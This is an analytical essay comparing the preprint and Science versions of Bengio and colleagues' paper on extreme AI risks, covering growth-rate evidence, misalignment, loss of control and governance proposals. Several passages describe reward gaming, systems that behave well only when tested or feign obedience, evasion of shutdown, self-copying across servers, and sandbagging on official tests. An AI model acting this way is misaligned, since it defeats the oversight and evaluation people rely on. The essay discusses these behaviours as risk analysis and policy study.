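| Weapons | "could threaten with or use autonomous or biological weapons" | "could autonomously deploy a variety of weapons, including biological ones" | Unknown origin |
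| Extinction | "marginalization or even extinction of humanity" | "marginalization or extinction of humanity" | Warning already in November; the loss of "even" is of unknown origin |

The same label keeps coming up because no known testimony or journal rule explains who wanted these changes. The texts alone are enough to judge whether the new wording makes a better case.

### The pace of progress

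The preprint began with GPT-2's trouble with counting and a list of what AI systems could do four years later. Bengio and colleagues gave no source for the remark about counting, and a few paragraphs later they called the rate of improvement "already staggering". The *Science* article omits both passages. It starts by acknowledging that present systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them. That sentence was already in the preprint's second paragraph, so the sober new opening comes mostly from deleting what preceded it.

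Three growth rates now support the claim that there is "much room for further advances". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* reports that each year, investment in training state-of-the-art models triples, AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient. Because these gains multiply, a developer that tripled its spending could do a training run next year worth about ten of this year's, though the article doesn't include this calculation.

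Readers can check the new growth rates, which they could not do with "staggering". But the rates measure what developers put into AI systems, while the GPT-2 story described, if loosely, what the systems could do. Ten times as much effective computing does not make a system ten times as capable, and the passage has no measure of how fast abilities are growing.

Both texts say that technology companies have the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The author's version makes this older claim easier to check by giving the numbers in a note in its reference list. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, or more than $100 million for the whole process according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At Altman's figure, a run 100 times larger would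 cost about $10 billion, which Alphabet could easily afford. A run 1,000 times larger would take nearly all of those holdings.

### Where the figures come from

All three growth rates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, or from researchers who worked there, so the reader is relying on one group's methods for all of them.

The figure for the tripling of investment comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The cost of computing for the final training run grew about 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). But most of those systems were small, with a trend line that runs from two cents to $80,000. For 25 large-scale systems released since late 2015, the cost grew only about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). The sentence in *Science* is about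 "state-of-the-art models", so the slower rate is more relevant.

The higher figure has some support. Epoch AI pointed out that the slower rate could not last, because ordinary systems would soon have overtaken the largest ones. A few very expensive early systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had also made the later growth look slow. Still, using 1.6 instead of three lowers the yearly growth from tenfold to between five- and sixfold, and after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20. The estimates also leave out salaries and failed experiments, so they cover less than "investment in training" suggests.

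The figure for growth in training costs in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" has held up better than its source, a 2023 study, suggested it would. The study's best guess was that spending would grow by only about 1.6 times a year from 2025 onwards, but Epoch AI (2026) puts the growth at 3.5 times a year.

The figure for chips has firmer support. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine learning chips, or grows 1.4-fold a year. That estimate uses 32-bit arithmetic, a fairly precise number format. Developers have increasingly moved to less precise formats, in which the same chip can run several times faster, so 1.4 probably understates their gains. The study came out on 9 November 2023, after the October version and three days before the revision, so the authors could hardly have used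 it in either preprint. The sources for the other two rates had been available since the previous winter.

More recently, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. It hardly improved until mid-2024, while the authors were preparing their article, and then rose quickly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The weakest match between a source and a sentence is the figure for algorithms. It comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, who studied only ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into categories. They fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on the effective amounts of data and computing. In simplified notation, the part for computing is

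effective compute = constant + *a* × (year − 2012) + *b* × log(compute).

The year is a proxy for better algorithms. A newer system can reach the same effective compute with less actual computing, and the amount needed falls by a factor of e^(*a*/*b*) each year. The central estimates of *a* and *b* are 0.159 and 0.154, which would give a factor of about 2.8. The paper's headline result is that the computing needed halves every nine months, which gives the yearly factor of 2.5 in *Science*.

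The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is very wide, running from four to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4 and eight times. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an earlier study that used a different method and found a halving time of 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7 times a year. The sentence in *Science* omits this uncertainty and applies the single number to "AI training algorithms" in general.

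By then the authors could have cited a study of language models, which are much closer to the general-purpose systems they were worried about. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) came out in March, two months before the article, which cites other papers from March and April. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, so citing this study would barely have changed the number.

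Later research has raised more doubts about using a single yearly rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), one design change, the move to the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), accounts for 72 percent of the gains at the scale of 2023 training runs, measured logarithmically. For small training runs, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, whereas 2.5 times a year would compound to more than 9,000-fold. Direct comparisons between individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of around ten times a year, by a method its authors consider "quite unreliable".

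The fourth new figure is an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. At about this point, the author's version cites a 2022 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, and the online almanac that the authors consulted in February 2024. The co-author Ashwin Acharya helped write the study. The figure is reasonable evidence that safety is a small field. But in *Science* it follows a sentence about the "vast resources" going into more powerful AI, and a count of papers doesn't measure resources. A company can spend heavily on safety and publish little, and one large training run can cost more than hundreds of theoretical papers. The percentage also depends on which papers count as safety research.

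Some Chinese readers got higher figures for how fast chips and algorithms improve. Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, which the co-author Lan Xue heads, provided a translation that appeared beside the English text of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The translator correctly rendered "tripling" as an increase of two times, but wrote that chips and algorithms would improve by 1.4 and 2.5 times. Read the same way, this means 2.4 and 3.5 times as good each year. The translator also put both rates in the future tense, although they describe past trends. The higher figures are partly due to the English phrase "1.4 times more cost-effective", which can mean either 1.4 or 2.4 times as cost-effective.

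### Why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal

The preprint explained misalignment only briefly, saying that no one knew how to align AI reliably and that developers in a race might skimp on testing. A sceptical reader could fairly ask why a careful developer would have this problem. In *Science*, the authors answer with two mechanisms.

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to handle customer complaints by giving it a point whenever a customer does not write back within a week. The company wants the assistant to solve problems, but it can also earn points by sending replies so confusing that customers give up. This example illustrates the first mechanism, in which a system learns to pursue what the reward literally specifies, which can differ from what its developers intended.

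Now suppose the company fixes the reward by having an expert read every case and give a point only if the assistant solved the problem. In all the training cases, however, the right answer happened to be in the product manual. An assistant that learned to solve problems would earn the same points as one that learned to quote the manual, so the company can't tell which it has. Then a new product arrives with a mistake in its manual, and the assistant that learned to quote the manual confidently passes the mistake on to customers. The reward was right, but the training data included no cases where the manual was wrong.

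This is an improvement. "No one currently knows" describes the state of a field, which lay readers have to take on trust. The two mechanisms are claims about how training works, which readers can follow and critics can dispute. They also show why good intentions and thorough testing might not be enough, a point the preprint made less clear by emphasising developers' haste.

The new passage makes one claim that is slightly too strong. It is almost trivially true that training data "never captures all relevant situations", but it doesn't follow that a system will "pursue undesirable goals" in the situations the data misses. The system may simply perform badly, like a translation program that produces nonsense when it meets an unfamiliar dialect. The concern about losing control depends on the worse case, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers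 have studied that case, and the author's version cites two papers on it in its discussion of robustness, but the passage on risk presents it as the normal outcome.

The authors knew all of this without a reviewer's help. David Krueger had co-written one of those two papers in 2022. On the problem of rewards, the author's version seems to cite a 2019 paper that Gillian Hadfield co-wrote, which compares alignment with contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. A reviewer, an editor or one of the other authors may well have asked for an explanation.

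The old claim also partly remains. The new passage begins with "Without R&D breakthroughs", which implies that reliable methods do not yet exist. This wording is more hopeful because it allows for a breakthrough, and it leads into the article's research proposals.

### Loss of control

The preprint says that advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented control challenges, while the *Science* version says that AI "may soon pose" them. The preprint's claim is about systems that did not yet exist, and it gives no date for their arrival. The *Science* version refers to AI in general and adds "soon". The authors became less certain that the problem would arise but suggested that it might arise earlier.

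The Science article newly admits that nobody knows how the future of AI will unfold, but this has a limited effect. The forecast that follows is nearly the same as in the preprint, and its word "possibility" already implied some uncertainty. Soon afterwards, in a sentence that was not in the preprint, the authors write that they "expect a massive increase" in AI's deployment, opportunities and risks as it "matches and surpasses human workers". This assumes that AI will match and surpass them.

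The authors also changed their argument for early action. They had written that the world took decades to confront climate change and that for AI "decades could be too long". In *Science* they argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. This is the better argument for a reader who doubts their forecast, because it can hold even if the danger is fairly unlikely. But they assert this without arguing for it, and early rules can also do damage, for example by writing a poor safety standard into law before anyone knows what a good one looks like.

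Further on, the journal article says that AI systems "might" copy themselves across server networks, where the preprint said they "could". The authors evidently expected readers to question this claim. In the extracts that Akash posted, this sentence has two of the article's 15 numbered references, while the claim about AI's progress in hacking only points to the supplement. One of the two is probably a 2023 evaluation of language-model agents on autonomous tasks, which the author's version cites at about this point.

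The sentence on weapons became more direct. The 2023 preprint said that AI systems in open conflict could "threaten with or use" autonomous or biological weapons. The *Science* version says they could "autonomously deploy a variety of weapons, including biological ones", and doesn't mention threats. It also gives less support for the claim. The preprint said that AI's access to such technology would continue existing trends to automate military activity, biological research and AI development, whereas *Science* mentions only military activity. That may explain how an AI system would come to control drones, but it doesn't explain how it would get hold of a pathogen, as the preprint's mention of biological research did.

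The *Science* version also drops part of the argument that people might simply hand over control. In the preprint, companies, governments and armies "might be forced" to rely on AI because their competitors would otherwise overtake them. In *Science* they may do so "in the name of efficiency". An organisation that fears for its survival has much less choice about taking the risk than one that only wants to be efficient. Competitive pressure returns in the later section on governance, but the risk passage no longer explains why sensible people would give up control. Its wording also became more certain. In the preprint, AI systems "may not need" to plot for influence that people freely give them, and in *Science* they "will not need" to.

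The warning of human extinction stayed, but "marginalization or even extinction" became "marginalization or extinction". Dropping "even" removes a small signal that extinction is the extreme end of the range. The deletion may have been routine copyediting, so it is weak evidence of a change in view.

### Passages missing from the journal text

The risk passages are shorter in *Science* than in the author's version, whose reference list indicates what is missing. The list includes sources on how developers adapted GPT-4 to use other software and run chemistry experiments, which the preprint used to show that companies were already making AI more autonomous. It also includes sources on AI assistants that write computer code, which the preprint used to suggest how future systems might plant security flaws. The printed article omits both examples and states only that companies are working on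 autonomous AI.

The *Science* article also omits the preprint's reply to the objection that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, keeping only a phrase about "the amplification of ongoing harms". The reply probably remains in the author's version, which still cites an essay Jan Brauner co-wrote on the same question, just before its sources on technical research. The cut is odd because Policy Forum contributors are supposed to acknowledge other views.

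The preprint warned that AI could weaken people's shared understanding of reality, help terrorists and, in the hands of a few powerful actors, worsen global inequities. The *Science* version drops these three social harms but keeps crime, manipulation, surveillance and automated warfare. It also drops the condition that the risks arise if systems "are not carefully designed and deployed", which makes the remaining warnings sound firmer.

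The authors probably shortened the text because of the journal's word limit, and they needed room for their longer proposals. It is not known why they cut these passages and kept others.

One late change improved the argument. The preprint described the risks only after stating that humanity was not on track to handle them. In *Science*, that statement follows the warning of extinction, when readers already know which risks it refers to. The author's version probably still has the older order, because its sources on safety publications come before those on social harms.

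### Whether the authors became more cautious

The article sounds calmer than the preprint, but the authors had not become less worried. The day after the article came out, Brauner, one of its organisers, used stronger language in a University of Oxford press release. He warned of "AI robot soldiers and fully autonomous killer drones" and of AI systems that try to evade being switched off. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which had also gone from science fiction to reality within a few years.

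The journal article hedges some claims more than the preprint did and others less. "Will" became "may" for the control problem, but "may not" became "will not" for systems that are freely given power. The forecast and the warning of extinction are practically unchanged. A reader who found the preprint alarmist would have little reason to think the authors had conceded the point.

The article is better supported than the preprint, but only in parts. Its explanation of misalignment is much stronger. Its case for continued progress at least rests on numbers that people can check, although two of the three growth rates fit their sources poorly. The steps from a misaligned system to a catastrophe were already the most speculative part of the preprint, and the article supports them with fewer examples and a weaker account of why people would hand over control.

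## What changed in the research and governance proposals

The Science version shortens the passages on risk and gives much of the saved space to proposals. Most of the demands were already in the November version. The main additions concern how governments could find out what an AI system can do, and what they should require while that is uncertain.

### One list of research problems becomes two

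In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues put five technical problems in a single list, and in November they added inclusive AI development. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they sorted the problems by purpose. Some are about making AI reliably safe, while solving the others would help governments regulate AI, or limit the harm when safety measures and regulation fail.

| Research problem | October version | Purpose in *Science* |
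|---|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | Listed | Making AI safe |
| Robustness | Listed | Making AI safe |
| Interpretability | Listed | Making AI safe |
| Inclusive AI development | Absent, added in November | Making AI safe |
| Emerging challenges | Listed | Making AI safe |
| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Listed as "Risk evaluations" | Governing AI or limiting harm |
| Evaluating AI alignment | Absent | Governing AI or limiting harm |
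| Risk assessment | Absent | Governing AI or limiting harm |
| Resilience | Absent | Governing AI or limiting harm |

According to the paper, making AI safe will take breakthroughs. Until these arrive, a developer has to choose between building a system that may be unsafe and falling behind a competitor who accepts the risk. The governance problems need only "progress", so useful results could come sooner. For example, a regulator could use a better test of an AI system's hacking ability next year, even if nobody had learned to align a powerful system by then.

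The *Science* article is also franker about the possibility of failure. The October preprint said that society "can and must pursue research breakthroughs". The *Science* article says that its authors don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. If safety remains too difficult, it says, "extreme governance measures" would be necessary to stop companies from cutting corners. It doesn't define these measures, but the powers to license and halt development are the obvious candidates. The research agenda therefore now supports the case for regulation, because governments will have to impose more restrictions if researchers make less progress.

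"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" argues for more research because few people have worked on these problems, so additional work may help. That is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the problems are solvable. A field can be small because it is new, or because its problems are so hard that few researchers know where to start.

One claim became too strong in the *Science* version. In October, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" said that some of the problems were unlikely to go away as systems became more capable. The *Science* version says that developers cannot solve them simply by using more computing power to train bigger models. A few lines later, it more accurately concedes that some aspects of robustness do improve with scale, while others stay the same or get worse.

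They also updated the item on emerging challenges. In October they had seen certain failures, such as a system that pretends to obey, only in "theoretical models", and in May 2024 they had seen them in "theory or lab experiments". A January 2024 experiment on language models trained to deceive, which the author's version cites, may explain the new wording. Under inclusive development, they call for ways to reduce bias and to include the values of the many populations that AI will affect, as the November citation of Amartya Sen had suggested.

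### What a test can and cannot establish

The October preprint had only two sentences on testing and called for better ways to find hazardous abilities early. The *Science* article adds that current tests "can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out".

Testers need only one success to show that a system can break into a certain kind of server, but repeated failures don't rule it out. Suppose the system fails 100 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below about 3 percent. At a rate just under that, a million attempts by users could still lead to almost 30,000 break-ins. The estimate also applies only to that kind of server, those instructions and that version of the system. The result may be very different if someone gives the system better tools or trains it further on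 examples of hacking.

The authors conclude that any decision that relies on a system staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. If a regulator thinks a system becomes dangerous when it can complete half the tasks in a hacking test, the strict rules should apply well before that, perhaps at a fifth. The margin allows for abilities the testers missed and for later improvements to the system. Because a wide margin also restricts harmless systems, developers have a reason to pay for better tests, which would justify a smaller one.

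The argument is sound, but the paper offers no method for choosing the margin. A margin also works best when abilities grow gradually, and the paper says that unforeseen capabilities "appear spontaneously". If one version of a system completes a fifth of the tasks and the next completes most of them, the developer may cross the whole margin in a single training run. The paper calls for research on predicting capabilities before training, which would help, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

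The new item on evaluating alignment concerns what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. The authors expect that AI systems will eventually have highly dangerous abilities if progress continues. Tests of ability will then no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, so developers will need to know how a system is inclined to use its abilities.

Watching the system's behaviour may not settle this, because an advanced system might behave well only during tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) later supported this concern, finding that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance.

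A larger safety margin doesn't help when a system behaves well because it has recognised the test, since it will pass however strict the threshold is. The regulator would need some way to look inside the system, so this part of the governance research depends on interpretability, which the paper lists among the problems that need a breakthrough.

No testimony shows who, if anyone, asked for the longer discussion of testing. The main distinction was already available to the authors in October, when they cited *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper Bengio co-wrote that separates dangerous abilities from a system's tendency to use them. They could have expanded the passage on their own, although a reviewer may have asked how reliable such tests are.

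The item on risk assessment covers the society around an AI system as well as the system itself. For example, a program that writes convincing fraudulent emails does more damage where banks transfer money on an emailed request than where they call the customer first. The paper describes rigorous risk assessment as still an "open challenge" for systems with so many abilities and uses, which is awkward because its governance plan would make such assessment compulsory. In the meantime, governments can demand the best available assessment, but they shouldn't treat it as a reliable measurement.

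Resilience means preparing for cases where someone misuses AI anyway. The paper calls for tools to detect and defend against large influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks. These tools are useful even against a developer who ignores every rule. But the paper predicts that AI systems will eventually get around defences built by people. Society would then need AI-based defences, which it could trust only if researchers had already learned to make AI safe and aligned. Resilience therefore gives researchers time for this harder work but does not replace it.

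### Credit for existing rules

In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had "no comparable governance frameworks" to those for medicines, finance and nuclear energy. In *Science*, they call AI's frameworks "far less developed". They credit China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom with important initial steps towards accountability for developers, outside audits and industry standards. But they note that these measures are often voluntary, apply only in some places, and leave out military systems and systems still under development. They still conclude that the plans "fall critically short".

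Later events explain part of this concession. On 30 October 2023, six days after the paper's release, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety test results to the government. European lawmakers were still arguing over the AI Act when the October version came out, according to *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. The author's version cites a January 2024 text of the Act. An article on AI governance that ignored both measures would have looked out of date in May.

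The other two credits need a different explanation. The British policy paper cited dates from March 2023 and the Chinese rules from July 2023, so the authors could have mentioned both in October. Perhaps they knew of both but did not consider them comparable to the regulation of medicines. A reviewer with a policy background could well have objected to "no comparable governance frameworks", and *Science*'s instruction to acknowledge other views would have favoured a milder phrase. But the authors may also have corrected the phrase themselves while updating the section.

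| Change in the governance proposals | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for American and European measures | Datable event | The executive order and the cited text of the AI Act came after the October version |
| Credit for Chinese and British measures | Unknown origin | Both measures are older than the October version |
| Duty to show that risks are acceptable, limits on autonomy, power to halt deployment | Already in November | The authors added them to arXiv v2 |
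| Automatic triggers, auditor access, detailed safety cases, wider liability | Unknown origin | No later event required them, and no testimony credits a reviewer |

The authors probably wrote one sentence in response to the American order, although they don't name it. They write that policy should do more than make companies report "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations" shortly before release. The order had been public for 13 days when they posted the November version, so they could have made even this change before the journal version. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed one of the measures the authors had credited.

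### Requirements that switch on at a milestone

Governments have to write rules for AI while experts disagree about how fast it will improve. The paper proposes that legislators define milestones for AI capabilities in advance and attach legal requirements to them. If AI advances quickly, the strict requirements would take effect automatically, without another vote.

The authors consider it politically feasible to tie stricter rules to what AI systems can do, because legislators may accept such rules even if they disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Suppose one legislator expects AI systems to be able to run serious cyberattacks on their own within three years, while another thinks it will take thirty. They are unlikely to agree on how strict the rules should be today, but both may accept a law that requires much stronger security from a developer once its system reaches that point.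 The first expects the law to be ready in time, and the second expects it to cost companies nothing for decades.

The October version already called for safety standards "that depend on model capabilities" and asked companies to make if-then commitments. The *Science* version proposes a legal form of the same idea, in which a system reaching a capability milestone would automatically trigger a response. It also calls on developers to address the risks of next-generation systems before taking dangerous steps, so some duties would apply before a system reaches that milestone.

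The paper's own argument about testing points to a weakness in the plan. The requirements take effect only if someone notices that a system has reached the milestone, and tests can miss this. A developer who wants to avoid the requirements has little reason to look hard, and could train the system to do badly on the official test. Large safety margins and outside testers reduce the problem. The political agreement may not last either, since sceptical legislators could try to repeal the law when the milestone gets close.

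The authors are less clear about the other half of the rule, that if progress slows, "the requirements relax accordingly". They may only mean that requirements would stay lower than under rapid progress, since a system that can help design a pathogen doesn't need less security just because the next system is no better. Relaxing a rule could also make sense once defences have caught up with a threat, but slow progress in AI doesn't guarantee that they will.

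### Access for outside auditors

In October the authors wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before release. In *Science* they want developers to admit external auditors from the start of development. The auditors would work on the developer's premises, with full access to the system's internals ("white box" access) and permission to train the system further ("fine-tuning").

An auditor who can only type questions into a system often can't interpret its answers. A system that refuses to explain how to modify a virus may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning can help distinguish the two cases. If a little further training removes the refusals and the system then gives correct instructions, the knowledge was already there, and a thief or a careless customer could bring it out in the same way. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the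 system's internal calculations. That could help with systems that behave differently during tests, although it depends on interpretability methods that are still immature.

The earlier start matters because some dangers come before release. An employee could misuse an unreleased model, a foreign government could steal it, or the model could escape from a poorly secured test. An audit shortly before release would be too late to prevent these. It would also put pressure on the auditor, because the company would already have spent the money and announced a release date.

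The *Science* version also adds large-scale persuasion and weapons development to the list of abilities to look for. It proposes requiring developers to register key information about their frontier systems and the data behind them throughout the systems' life, whereas the October version proposed only "model registration".

This access conflicts somewhat with the demand for security that could withstand state-level hackers, because every additional person who can reach the inside of a model is another possible source of leaks. Having auditors work on site reduces the risk, since the model's files can stay in the building, but the authors don't discuss how to vet the auditors or who should pay them. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as the history of financial auditing shows.

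### Safety cases

The November version added a duty on developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. The *Science* article proposes that they do this by writing a safety case, which identifies the possible hazards, describes the protections, and argues from evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. The claims must be falsifiable. The method comes from aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies already have to make such a case.

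In a simplified example, a developer wants to sell an AI coding assistant, and the regulator worries that it could help beginners break into company networks. The developer claims that the assistant gives beginners no significant help. The regulator defines "no significant help" to mean that access to the assistant raises the share of beginners who break into a test network by at most five percentage points.

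To test the claim, the developer recruits 400 volunteers and gives half of them the assistant and half only a search engine. Four of the 200 people with the assistant succeed, compared with three of the other 200. The difference is half a percentage point and, even with the statistical uncertainty, is unlikely to be as large as five points, so the test does not refute the claim.

An outside auditor then fine-tunes the assistant so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and repeats the trial with new volunteers. This time 16 out of 200 succeed with the assistant, 6.5 percentage points more than with the search engine. The claim therefore fails for anyone who can retrain the assistant. The developer can still make its case if it also shows that outsiders cannot retrain the assistant or steal the model's files.

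"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the Science article, asks developers to keep risks "within acceptable limits", which leaves governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. The University of Oxford's press release made this standard sound much stricter than it is, saying that companies would have to demonstrate that their systems "cannot cause harm". No developer could show that, just as no aircraft manufacturer can show that its planes will never crash.

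The main objection is that regulators may not have the skill to judge a safety case. A company could submit hundreds of pages of technical argument, and an agency with few specialists might miss a mistake and approve them. The paper partly accepts that expertise is scarce. It says it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the "immense expertise" that reliable evaluation requires, and it uses this as a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who know their own systems best.

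The *Science* article proposes that governments take an active role in judging safety cases rather than being "passive recipients" of them. Governments would set the risk thresholds, write down good practice, and hire experts and outside auditors to check the arguments. They would also run their own evaluations and hold developers liable if a safety claim later proved false.

This reply is only partly convincing. Checking an argument usually takes less work than producing one, so a small agency can do more by reviewing safety cases than by testing every system itself. But a company has a motive to hide the weak points of its case, and finding them may take as much skill as writing it. Independent evaluations require expertise that governments lack, which is why the proposals also include far more money and staff for regulators. Liability encourages companies to be honest, but a court can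 act only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The comparison with aviation has limits too. Engineers understand the physics of flight and have a long record of accidents to learn from, and an aeroplane does not change its behaviour to pass an inspection. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warns that advanced AI differs from other technologies in its potential to "behave in an adversarial manner". With present methods, a developer might be unable to make an honest safety case for a very capable system, in which case the requirement would act as a ban until research improved. Its authors would probably accept that result, but a reader who thinks the paper's forecasts are exaggerated would consider it a serious drawback.

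Their political argument for safety cases is stronger. Systems that can't do very much are easier to show to be safe, so their developers would have little to prove. People who disagree about the future of AI could therefore support the same rule, as with the automatic triggers.

### Liability for unpredictable systems

The *Science* version kept the demand that developers be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and extended it to harms that "foreseeably arise" from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

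The addition covers harm from AI behaviour that a developer could not have predicted. Suppose a company releases an AI agent that can make payments, and the agent empties a customer's account in a way no engineer expected. The company could argue that it could not have foreseen this behaviour, but under the new wording it would still be accountable if it could have foreseen that an unpredictable agent with access to bank accounts would eventually lose someone's money. Without such a rule, a developer might be better off knowing less about its own system.

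The authors also ask regulators to clarify responsibilities under "existing liability frameworks", another small concession that ordinary law already covers some of the damage. Limiting liability to harms that can be "prevented" still leaves room for argument, since a company may claim that it could have prevented the harm only by not releasing the system. In many cases the authors would presumably reply that it should not have released it. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The authors therefore present it as one incentive among several, alongside evaluations and safety cases.

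### Licences and if-then commitments

The *Science* version keeps the strongest proposed government powers, including licensing, almost unchanged. The only real addition since November is a one-sentence call for governments to build these capacities now.

The demand is milder in the Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The translator replaced "license" with a word that means "manage", and "halt" with one that usually means "suspend". The translation also omits the condition that the measures should last until adequate protections are ready. These differences may not reflect a political choice, since the translator also translated the growth rates imprecisely.

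Both versions ask for if-then commitments in nearly the same terms. The October preprint meant these commitments to bridge the time until regulations are "in place", which the *Science* article changed to "complete". The new word fits the article's concession that some rules now exist.

The Science version also adds a proposal that regulators use the best company commitments as a guide when they write standards for every company, in the hope of starting a "race-to-the-top". This could reward a careful company, because its competitors would have to adopt the same measures. It could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, if they expect any generous commitment to become a legal duty.

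Some companies published commitments of this kind. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's protections were insufficient. Their provisions for outside scrutiny were much weaker than the paper called for, since the companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

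By 2026 at least one of the halting promises had weakened. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The closest thing to a safety case in its new policy is its risk reports, which Anthropic prepares under rules it wrote itself.

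### The one-third figure

The authors also kept the demand that drew the most press attention, for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets. In *Science* they specify that the money should go towards the research problems they have just listed. That list is now longer and includes risk assessment and defences against misuse, so more kinds of work count towards the one-third.

Neither version gives evidence for the one-third figure. In October, Bengio and colleagues gave no source for it, though in the next sentence they cited *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (2021), a survey of research problems in machine learning. In the author's version, they cited the same survey for the one-third demand. The survey can support the claim that much work remains, but it doesn't show what share of a budget that work needs.

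The authors explain the one-third figure by saying that spending on safety should be "comparable" to spending on AI capabilities. If a company spends a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, capabilities get twice as much. The amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as adapting a model for customers. The authors may have had such a division in mind, or they may have used "comparable" loosely.

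Public statements by Gillian Hadfield and Yoshua Bengio explain why they want more money for AI safety, but not why they chose a third rather than a fifth or a half. In Oxford's press release, Hadfield said that AI companies were spending far less on safety than on more capable systems, and that a third "should be the minimum". According to Insurance Journal, Bengio told Reuters in October that the investment had to happen fast because AI was progressing much faster than the precautions.

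That month, a group of Chinese and Western scientists who had met at Ditchley Park in England also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced their statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting and also co-wrote "Managing AI Risks", so the repetition shows that they agreed on the figure but is not independent evidence for it.

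The small size of the field doesn't determine the amount either. A study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up 2 percent of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). This is the middle of the 1 to 3 percent range in *Science*, but it may not be an independent check, because the almanac cited for that range seems to come from the same observatory.

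The early critics in TIME focused on licensing, but the budget demand also has problems, because a company could meet it by relabeling existing work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that counted all such work as safety research might reach a third of its budget without doing anything new about loss of control. The longer list in *Science* makes this easier, because every developer wants robust products for commercial reasons. The authors propose no accounting rule or auditor for the budgets.

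A sudden increase could also waste money, because a company that had to multiply its safety budget within a year would struggle to spend it well if few researchers had the right training. Public funders might have to cut other useful work, such as AI for medicine, unless their total budget grew. Co-author Frank Hutter seems to have had a larger total in mind, since he said in Oxford's press release that the world needs "more research on AI, not less" and that academia needs more public money for trustworthy AI.

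A fixed share, even a round number, still has some practical value because it gives journalists, employees and legislators something specific to ask about when a company claims to take safety seriously. For that purpose, a clear definition of what counts toward the share matters more than the exact fraction, but neither version provides one.

The *Science* version suggests that governments could also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. These pay for results, so a laboratory would gain nothing by relabelling its existing work. They suit problems for which a funder can describe success in advance, such as developing a test that reliably detects hacking ability. They are harder to use for interpretability, where researchers do not yet agree on what counts as understanding a large model.

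## The title, the abstract and the claim of consensus

Many more people saw the article's title, its summary or a news story about it than read its four pages. All three differ from the preprint's, and the changes are not all in the same direction.

### The title and the one-sentence summary

The new title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, drops the word "era", which only shortens it. The more important change is the addition of "extreme", which directs attention to the worst outcomes. The October title covered every kind of risk from AI, and the preprint discussed them under the heading "Societal-scale risks", starting with social injustice.

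The article's scope did not narrow to match its title. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* still lists social injustice, crime and surveillance among the risks, and it never defines "extreme". The word occurs once in the body, where it describes the governance measures that would be needed if safety research failed. A reader can't tell whether mass surveillance counts as an extreme risk or whether the term covers only disasters such as human extinction.

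The choice also left the authors more exposed to the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because the printed text no longer includes their reply to it. No testimony shows who chose the word "extreme", but it need not have come from the journal, since Bengio had co-written the 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks".

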